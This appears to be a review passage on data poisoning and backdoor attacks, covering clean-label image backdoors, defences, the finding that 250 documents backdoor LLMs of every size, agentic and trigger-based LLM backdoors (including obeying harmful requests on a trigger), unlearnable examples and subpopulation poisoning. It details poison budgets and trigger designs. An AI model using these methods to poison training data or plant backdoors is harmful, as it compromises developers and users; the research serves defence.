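The wrong labels can make the attack detectable. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. A person looking at the poisoned images could see that their labels were wrong.

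A clean-label attack avoids this by marking only images that already belong to the target class. The simplest version mostly fails. When Tsipras and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The basic attack, which uses wrong labels, was very effective with 75 images. A network can recognise a bird labelled "bird" without relying on the trigger, and once it does so confidently, the example has little further effect on its weights. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri saw an effect from one to three correctly labelled images, but they counted small rises in probability as well as changes in the predicted label.

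Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image x with correct label y to

the x′ that maximises ℓ(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 300

Here f is a separate network that the attacker trained beforehand. On the 0 to 255 brightness scale, the limit is equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5. The images the researchers inspected still matched their labels. With 75 altered images, the attack success rate passed 50% for half the classes, and accuracy on ordinary test images did not noticeably change.

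To check the explanation, the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned images and measured the network's loss on them throughout training. The loss stayed high, so the network was using the trigger to classify them. Random noise also makes images harder to recognise, but only small amounts of it helped the attack. The researchers suggest that the network learns from very noisy images to use the trigger when there is no other evidence, but at test time the trigger has to outweigh a clearly visible dog or truck. Adversarial changes prepare the network for this because they add evidence for a wrong class, which the trigger must outweigh during training too.

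An attacker can also plant a faint trigger in the training data and later use a more visible version of it. Whenever a faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, a fully visible version succeeded nearly every time.

Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often than attacks with wrong labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The gap has narrowed. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) poisons 0.05% of the training set, and the attacker needs only examples of the target class, whereas earlier methods required knowledge of the whole training set. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that clean-label poison defeats simple label checks and basic statistical filters. Without wrong labels to look for, a defender has to recognise the trigger itself.

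### Telling a trigger from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no general method can do this. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attacker can use an ordinary object as a trigger. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat".
2. Honest data can contain the same kind of link. Some cat owners photograph their pets in hats, and ordinary datasets already contain natural backdoors.
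3. A defender who has only the dataset sees the same pictures and labels in both cases. Any detection method must therefore give the same answer for both, and one of those answers is wrong.
4. Classical statistics gets round this problem by assuming that honest data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve, and looking for points that don't fit. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

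They conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. This is convincing for a defender who has only the data. A developer who also knows who supplied each picture might notice that all the cats in hats came from one new account. The argument also doesn't rule out methods that catch common triggers, such as coloured squares, which rarely occur in photographs by chance. A developer may not need to know who put the hats there, because an attacker can exploit the shortcut regardless.

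Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and explain how each can fail. The last row is their own proposal.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | The attacker can use something else, such as a hat |
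| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Clean-label poison can help, because it shows real members of the class |
| Features common enough to outnumber the poison are sufficient for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples |
| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | A natural feature may be stronger |

### Feature strength

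To make the last assumption precise, Khaddaj and colleagues treat a feature φ as a yes-or-no test on an input, such as whether the picture contains a hat. The support of φ in a training set S is the set of examples that pass:

Φ(S) = all examples (x, y) in S with φ(x) = 1

They measure the model's output on an example by its margin, which is the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. For a poisoned example, this is the label the attacker chose. They then define

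g(k) = average margin on an example with the feature, after training on data that leave out this example and contain exactly k others with the feature

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The strength s(k) is therefore the effect of one more example on the average margin. For example, if the average margin were 1.00 after training with 100 marked images and 1.03 with 101, the strength at 100 would be 0.03. One more photograph containing grass would change a model much less, because its training data already includes thousands.

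Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally large support. They justify this by the attack's success. Without poison, the model rarely gives marked images the attacker's label, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g is high once all p poisoned examples are present. The trigger's average strength as poisoned examples are added is (g(p) − g(0))/p, so its strength must be at least that large at some point between 0 and p.

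Calculating strength this way requires knowing which examples have the trigger, which is what the defender wants to find out. The researchers therefore trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the results to estimate a weight w(z, i), the effect of including training example i on the margin for example z. For any group of examples, the strength of the feature they share is approximately the average, over all z in the group, of

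(mean w(z, i) for i inside the group) − (mean w(z, i) for i outside it)

Poisoned examples form a group whose members strongly raise one another's margins. Finding the group with the largest total effect exactly would take too long, so the defence starts from a random group and swaps examples in and out as long as this increases the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes. It then removes the examples that appear most often in the resulting groups, usually a tenth of the training set, and trains a new model on the rest.

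The next table compares attack success rates in five of the eight experiments. Spectral signatures, an older defence, assumes that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve performance on clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Feature strength |
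|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong labels | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Clean-label, altered images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, unaltered images | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, unaltered images | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

Feature strength was clearly better only against the clean-label attacks on unaltered images. Inverse self-paced learning was slightly better in the other six experiments and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for feature strength. Each feature-strength experiment also took 16 graphics processors about a day, even with small networks and tiny images. The method requires training 100,000 copies of a network, which is impractical for a large language model.

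The defense nearly failed in the case shown in the second row of the table. So much of the training set was poisoned that a random half contained enough marked images to teach the trigger fully, and adding one more made no difference. The strength measured at that point was close to zero even though the attack worked 96% of the time. A large slope somewhere between 0 and p does not guarantee a large slope where the defender measures it. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, raising the AUC for separating poisoned from clean examples by their estimated strength from 0.61 to 0.99. But the researchers diagnosed the problem using their knowledge of which images they had poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which was right.

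The method must fail when a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, because it will remove the examples with the natural feature and leave the poisoned ones in place. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason to prefer removing the planted one. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove the most exploitable shortcut, but the attacker's backdoor still works. The defence also deletes a fixed tenth of the training set, even if nobody has poisoned it.

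### 250 documents

Language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of this text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

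The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token, and it rises as text becomes less predictable.

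The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the largest model had required the same percentage as the smallest, poisoning it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

A developer therefore can't dilute this kind of poison by collecting more text. Extra clean data add no counterexamples, as with rare patterns in images, and a larger training set gives the attacker more places to insert documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

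The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning too. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. But in a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text after the poisoning slowly lowered the success rate.

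The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It adds that the difficulty of getting text into a training set limits attackers more than the number of documents they need.

A harder behaviour may require many more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent carry out an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as in the 250 documents. After further training on clean data, they tested a model with 4 billion parameters 32 times on each prompt. When the trigger was a rare string, the model carried out the command at least once on 10.5% of prompts. This rose to 92.7% when the trigger was text that occurs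 naturally in the agent's work. Larger models were more vulnerable to both kinds of trigger.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

A backdoor's success can depend on the clean data as well as the number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning experiments by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, backdoors usually stayed tied to their triggers only if poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in *Homeopathic Learning*, where poison that did almost nothing alone produced a working backdoor once they added clean data.

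The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no sign of it. The researchers told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they fine-tuned it on those lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users, it answered 72.0% of ordinary questions from Michael in German, and none from anybody else.

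Longer training does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4.0% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

Three other experiments gave similar results without hidden signals in numbers:

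| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete bird names, given to Michael | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, under a prompt that asks for it | Harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Labels a 5, 6, 8 or 9 with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

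These results vary in strength. The bird-name experiment used an AI judge to score the answers, and the researchers found it lenient. In the cheating experiment, the rates are the highest reached during each run, and the untrained model already scored 4.3%. In the digit experiment, the poison alone created a backdoor: the patch almost always turned digits from 0 to 4 into a 7. Adding clean data extended the backdoor to digits that the researchers had never poisoned.

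### Why contrast helps

One possible explanation is that clean data make the trigger more informative. If every training example mentions Michael, the name can't help the model predict which answers should have the trait. Once most examples mention other people or nobody, the name perfectly separates answers with the trait from those without it. In line with this, removing the names from all examples reduced the German rate to zero in all nine settings tested.

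This explanation is incomplete, because the German rate was also zero when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers. Those examples did not mention Michael or show the trait either, so the name predicted the trait as well as before. But number lists now appeared only in the poisoned examples, so the task predicted the trait as well as the name did. Clean number lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only predictor.

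Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model with one input for the task and one for the trigger. A penalty on large weights keeps the new model close to the original. The task is a much stronger signal than a name, so a small weight on it is enough to fit the poisoned data, and the penalty favours that solution. The trait then stays hidden, because ordinary questions do not involve number lists. The share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

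L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | L |
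|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 |

Adding more poison doesn't help without contrast, adding unrelated clean data doesn't help at all, and contrast can't make up for too little poison. All three results agree with the main experiment.

Measurements inside two of the trained models also support the explanation. The researchers found the direction in which the original model's internal activity moves when the model is prompted to answer in German. In a model trained only on poison, activity moved in that direction for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for others. In the model trained on the mixture, it moved 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for others.

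The formula does not fit all the results. If the clean and poisoned tasks match exactly, it predicts a peak at 50% poisoned, but the German experiment peaked at 30%. It also predicts that poison alone never works, but Gemma 3 4B, another small model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. With a simpler optimiser, Gemma never learned it, even from a mixture. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the theoretical model as a simplified hypothesis.

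The clean-label attack works on a similar principle. A network can already predict the label of a correctly labelled bird from the bird itself, so Tsipras and colleagues had to make the bird harder to recognise before the network would learn the trigger. Clarke and colleagues instead added counterexamples to make the task a weaker explanation. Their result is also compatible with the 250-document study, in which every model trained on billions of clean tokens that provided plenty of text without the trigger for contrast.

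A developer could therefore fine-tune a model on a suspicious dataset alone, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with trusted data for the same task. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where each example came from, such as templates or tags, before combining datasets. They have not tested this, and it would not remove a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a user's name.

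## Poisoning without a trigger

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to add the trigger to an input after training. Some poisoning attacks need no trigger and harm the model only through its training data. The attacker may add a feature so easy to learn that the model learns little else, mislabel examples of one group, or change only the order in which the model is trained on the data.

### Patterns that crowd out the picture

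An availability attack aims to make a model inaccurate in general. In the most studied version, the attacker adds a faint change to each training image and leaves its label correct. A model trained on these images fits them well but does badly on ordinary images. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples.

One way to compute the changes is to choose both the changes δ and the weights θ to make the training loss as low as possible:

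min over δ and θ of the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with each δᵢ within a size limit

The changes make the images so easy to classify that training barely adjusts the weights any further. Another method does the reverse by using adversarial examples, which raise the loss of an already trained network.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked why such different methods all work. They separated the changes from the images and trained a linear classifier to predict each label from the change alone. The classifier fitted 91.5% to 100% of the changes, depending on the attack, but only 49.9% of the original CIFAR-10 images. The changes are therefore almost linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of pixel values is nearly enough to tell the classes apart.

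The researchers then made patterns with this property without optimising anything:

1. Choose a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class.
2. For each image, pick a random point near its class's corner.
3. Enlarge each number in that point into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives a coarse mosaic.
4. Make the mosaic faint and add it to the image.

This took less than three seconds for 100 classes of ImageNet, compared with more than seven hours for earlier methods. The test accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 79.7% to 11.0% on those classes and from 94.7% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. Accuracy fell because ordinary test images lack the patterns that the model learned to rely on. Each pattern is a spurious feature that the attacker invented. The attack works without a trigger, although the patterns could probably serve as triggers too.

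An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that linear separability is not enough for the attack to succeed, although they conclude that it is. Without the third step, the patterns were still separable, but accuracy stayed high when training used randomly cropped and flipped images.

The changes do not have to be linearly separable either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested autoregressive patterns, in which each pixel's change depends on those of its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of these changes, yet a network trained on the poisoned images had a test accuracy of 13.8%. A small convolutional network can tell the patterns apart, so the poison's effect probably depends on how easily the network being trained can learn them.

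An attacker needs to control most of the data to do much harm. When Yu and colleagues left 10% of CIFAR-10 clean, a network trained on the clean part alone reached 82.6% accuracy. Adding the poisoned 90% raised this to 85.7%, so the poisoned images helped little but did no damage. Poisoning every image of one class was more effective, cutting accuracy on that class to 2.7% and leaving the others at 94.7%.

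### Protecting personal images

An attack that makes images useless for training can also protect the people in them from face recognition. Yu and colleagues poisoned all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. A model trained on the dataset recognised those 50 in only 13.6% of unaltered photographs, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. Somebody who altered every photograph before posting it might get similar protection, but it would be weaker if friends posted unaltered ones.

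In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) tried more visible changes. In one version, they set an average of 22 of the 3,072 numbers in each CIFAR-10 image to full brightness, in positions that depended on the class. The best accuracy fell from above 70% to at most 40%.

Some tools instead alter a picture so that a network represents it much like a different picture. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, describes three such tools. Fawkes moves the representation of a face towards that of another person's face, Glaze moves the representation of an artwork towards another style, and Nightshade corrupts what an image generator learns about particular prompts.

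Developers have several ways round such protection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared adversarial training with a cheaper method called orthogonal projection. It first trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images, which finds one direction in pixel space for each class. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, the cleaned image is

x − QQᵀx

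This removes whatever part of the image lies along those directions. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Standard training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Yu and colleagues' patterns | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |
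| One altered pixel per class | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
| One pixel plus loss-minimising changes | 20.1% | 12.2% | 39.4% |

Adversarial training works against most of these poisons because it teaches the model to resist faint changes. It fails against the altered pixel, whose brightness can change by far more than the training limit. Ordinary data augmentation helps less. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, was the best of the four methods Yu and colleagues tried, but it raised accuracy to only 39.5%.

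Networks trained on poisoned images can also learn useful features that they don't use in their predictions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of poisoned networks on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 70.0% for the adversarial-example poison, compared with 36.0% for a network with random weights. This weakens the case for using such poisons to protect privacy, but retraining the last layer isn't a practical way to defeat them, since Yu and colleagues reached 82.6% with the same number of clean CIFAR-10 images.

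Starting from a pretrained model is more practical, and many developers already do so. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With Yu and colleagues' patterns, it reached 54.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.5% when trained from scratch and 84.1% on clean images.

Li and colleagues then designed a stronger poison, BAIT. They optimised each class's pattern so that adding it to an image of another class would make the model predict the pattern's label, as a trigger does. BAIT cut the pretrained model's accuracy to 14.4%. Only extreme JPEG compression, which visibly damaged the images, restored most of the accuracy.

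A developer may also notice the poison. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes checking whether a simple network fits the dataset suspiciously well, since a linear model fits only 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10. The owner of a published photo can't update copies that others have downloaded, so the photo's protection has to withstand methods invented later.

### Correct labels, shifted answers

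Made-up patterns leave the model guessing because ordinary images don't contain them. Non-robust features do occur in ordinary images, so an attacker can use them to produce particular wrong answers. Nakkiran derived this from the next-class experiment by Ilyas and colleagues:

1. In that experiment, a network learned from cats with faint deer patterns and the label "deer", and from the same shift for every other class. It labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly.
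2. To a network, labels are arbitrary names. If every training label moves back by one class, the network's answers move back too.
3. Moving the labels back restores the correct ones, so the altered cat is again labelled "cat". But the network now gives 43.7% of ordinary images the label of the previous class, and calls deer "cat" and cats "bird".

The training images look normal and have correct labels, but the attacker has planted a spurious correlation between faint deer patterns and the label "cat". The poisoned network would correctly classify only the images that the original network had assigned to the next class.

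Nakkiran inferred the 43.7% from the earlier results without running a new experiment. The attacker would also have to alter every training image. Yu and colleagues' tests offer some support, because poisoning with adversarial examples lowered accuracy to 6.3%. This is below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests the network had learned to associate some real features with the wrong classes.

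### Misleading adversarial training

In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a "stability attack" on adversarial training. The attacker strengthens non-robust features in the training images so that adversarial training can no longer reverse them, which makes the trained model easier to fool at test time.

For example, suppose a faint feature averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and adversarial training can shift it by 0.2. On clean data, this shift turns +0.1 into −0.1, so the model learns to ignore the feature. If an attacker first strengthens the feature to +0.3, the shift lowers it only to +0.1. The feature still predicts the label, so the model relies on it. In ordinary test images, the feature is back at +0.1, and a shift of 0.2 reverses it.

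Tao and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting like this one, the training limit must be at least the attacker's change plus the feature's original strength, here 0.3. A training limit twice the attacker's is enough for any data.

On CIFAR-10, with the usual training limit of 8/255, the poison lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 47.0% to 35.4%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only that would have thought the model had improved. Raising the training limit to 14/255 brought accuracy under attack back to 48.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 80.0%. The poisoning depends on altering most of the data, and it had almost no effect when 80% of the images were clean. It exaggerates existing correlations instead of creating new ones.

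Later results are mixed on whether adversarial training defeats poisons that target ordinary accuracy. Robust Unlearnable Examples was designed to withstand adversarial training, but it failed when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed the training settings, and accuracy reached 87.1%. The single altered pixel did withstand adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 review still lists adversarial training among the methods that can remove or suppress protective changes.

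### Poisoning one group

An attacker may want a model to fail on one kind of input and work normally on the rest. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues assume an attacker who can add training examples but can't see the existing ones or change test inputs. The attacker uses similar data to choose a group, either by known attributes such as age or by sorting examples into clusters with a neural network. The attacker then gives examples from that group the same wrong label and adds them to the training set.

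In a hypothetical example, a training set of 15,000 people includes a group of 45, of whom 40 earn less than $50,000 a year. An attacker adds 45 similar records, equal to 0.3% of the original data, and labels them as earning more. Now 50 of the group's 90 records have that label, so a model that fitted the group separately would predict high earnings for all its members.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers added about as many mislabelled images as the target cluster contained, which was around 180 images, or 0.7% of the training set. Error rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points in the five worst-hit clusters and by 1.3 points on other images. These five were chosen from 100 clusters after the results were known, so an attacker who had to pick one beforehand should expect a smaller increase. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also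 found large differences in susceptibility between groups in Adult, a census dataset used to predict income.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some models can't avoid this weakness. If a learning method treats each of k groups separately, an attacker needs to add at most n/k examples to a training set of n examples to have a better-than-even chance of changing the learned model. When a group has as many false labels as true ones, no one can tell from the data alone which are true. But real networks share information between groups, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. The researchers suggest that a diverse, carefully labelled validation set could expose an attack if it covers the targeted group.

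The same method can widen gaps between social groups. On Adult, the model's accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, which took it from above the model's original overall accuracy of 83.7% to below it. In gender classification of faces, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was the same at all three poisoning levels, which suggests that the test included very few such people. Jagielski and colleagues also cite two attacks by other researchers on models designed to meet fairness requirements.

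False labels create a spurious correlation when the mislabelled group is defined by features that do not determine the correct label. Age and ethnicity do not determine gender, so mislabelling the gender of older Latino faces creates a spurious link between those attributes and a gender label. A cluster of similar truck pictures may share only core features, which do determine the label. The false labels then outnumber the few correct ones without creating a spurious correlation. In both cases, an attacker needs few false labels if the group is small.

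An attacker who can remove or replace examples may not need false labels. For example, removing the few Waterbirds training images with mismatched backgrounds would strengthen an existing spurious correlation.

### Reordering clean data

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues study an attacker who changes only the order of the training data. Networks are usually trained on small random batches, so errors in individual updates tend to cancel out. An attacker can slow or undo learning by making the order non-random, for instance by sorting examples from low to high loss. Evtimov and colleagues point out that this requires control over the training process, which someone who only publishes data does not have.

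Reordering the training data could create a temporary spurious correlation without changing how often a feature appears with each label in the whole dataset. If the last batches of Waterbirds contained only birds on matching backgrounds, the model would finish training on data in which the background always predicted the label. An audit of the dataset wouldn't reveal the attack, but a developer can prevent it by shuffling the data with trusted code.

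## Does less reliance on spurious features protect against adversarial examples?

The evidence does not show that reducing a model's reliance on spurious features, such as image backgrounds, generally makes it harder to fool with small pixel changes. The few measurements mostly found small gains, no protection or harm. Adversarial training, in turn, often increases reliance on backgrounds. Researchers nonetheless often expect one repair to help with both problems. Ye and colleagues, for example, describe heavy reliance on spurious correlations as a major cause of both adversarial examples and failures on new kinds of data.

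### Why adversarial training can favour spurious features

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain the problem using linear regression. The model predicts a number Y from features X as a weighted sum ⟨X, θ⟩, where θ is the list of weights. Y depends only on the core features and some noise. The effect of an attack follows in three steps:

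1. The attacker adds a change δ, whose size in some norm is at most ε. This shifts the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩.
2. The largest shift the attacker can cause is ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights in what mathematicians call the dual norm. For an ℓ2 attack this is the ℓ2 norm, for an ℓ1 attack the ℓ∞ norm, and for an ℓ∞ attack the ℓ1 norm.
3. The attacker pushes the prediction away from the correct value, so the squared error becomes (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)².

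If the features and noise follow normal distributions, the average loss is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

Here σ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ is about 0.36. Adversarial training therefore penalises the dual norm of the weights, and it increases σ² if that reduces the norm enough.

If a spurious feature is an exact copy of the core feature, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or split that weight between the two and make the same predictions on ordinary data. In the last row of the table, the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, so a third of the weight has the same effect.

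| Weights (core, spurious) | Penalty norm, ℓ2 attack | Penalty norm, ℓ1 attack | Penalty norm, ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓ (spurious feature three times as large) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide one budget among all the features, so a model that uses more features has predictions that are harder to change. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the model's weight across features does not help. Relying on the larger spurious feature helps against all three attacks, because the same change is smaller relative to a larger feature.

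The split makes the model vulnerable to an attacker who can set the spurious feature. If the attacker reverses its sign, the model with weights of ½ and ½ predicts zero whatever the core feature is. The model that uses only the core feature is unaffected.

Even a weak ℓ2 attack during training makes some reliance on the spurious feature worthwhile when that feature is a noisy copy of the core feature. Moving a small weight b onto the spurious feature lowers the ℓ2 penalty roughly in proportion to b, while the extra ordinary error grows only with b².

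Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attacker's budget. For ℓ1 attacks, this share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which is 60% here. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model gave no weight to the spurious features until the researchers made them larger. When the researchers then disturbed the spurious correlation, performance always fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to core features.

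The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as a bird and its background do, so it does not cover a spurious tint over the whole picture. It also describes the ideal result of adversarial training with unlimited data.

### Tests on twenty image models

The researchers then tested 20 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each was a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 trained against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at one of five perturbation budgets. The next table compares them with networks trained in the standard way.

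| Benchmark | Measure | ℓ2 models | ℓ∞ models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when random backgrounds replace ones from the same class | Greater loss in 9 of 10 | Greater loss in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy lost when bird and background disagree | Greater loss in 10 of 10 | Greater loss in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to noise on the object, relative to the background | Lower | Lower |
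| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to noise on core regions, relative to spurious ones | Lower | No consistent fall |
| ObjectNet | Accuracy on household objects, relative to ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |

Adversarial training with large ℓ2 budgets had the largest effects. On ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9%. This agrees with the theory, in which ℓ2 training always encourages the use of spurious features and ℓ∞ training does so only under certain conditions.

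The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget scored only 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 75.8% after standard training. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on a new dataset by its accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to the whole image, this ratio was about the same for all the models. The ratio fell only on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual settings. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the object's rotation, so backgrounds may not explain the whole drop.

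Lost detail could explain some of the results too. Telling a gull from a crow may require fine detail that adversarial training makes a network ignore, while sea and forest are easy to tell apart without it. The background is more useful to a network that picks up less detail from the bird, even without the advantage of splitting the weight. Under either explanation, an attacker who can replace the background gains more control.

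The limit on the size of changes used in training helps to explain why the training did not discourage the use of backgrounds. Suppose a new background fills half of a 224 by 224 colour picture and changes each number there by 50 on the scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 size of this change is about 54 when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. The largest ℓ2 budget in the tests was 5, so the networks never trained on a change this large. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) likewise notes that the small changes used in adversarial training make it less practical against correlations with backgrounds.

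### Spurious features that help under attack

A spurious feature that small changes cannot reverse can make a model more accurate under attack. Moayeri and colleagues showed this by tinting CIFAR-10 pictures. In the most skewed version, they made 95% of the pictures from five classes redder and 95% of those from the other five greener. They trained ResNet-18 networks in the standard way and attacked them on test pictures with the same skew.

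The network was more accurate under attack when the correlation was stronger. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered pictures. The attacker could not remove the tint because it raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than a typical adversarial change. Brightness gave a similar result, as did real backgrounds in nearly all the ImageNet-9 tests.

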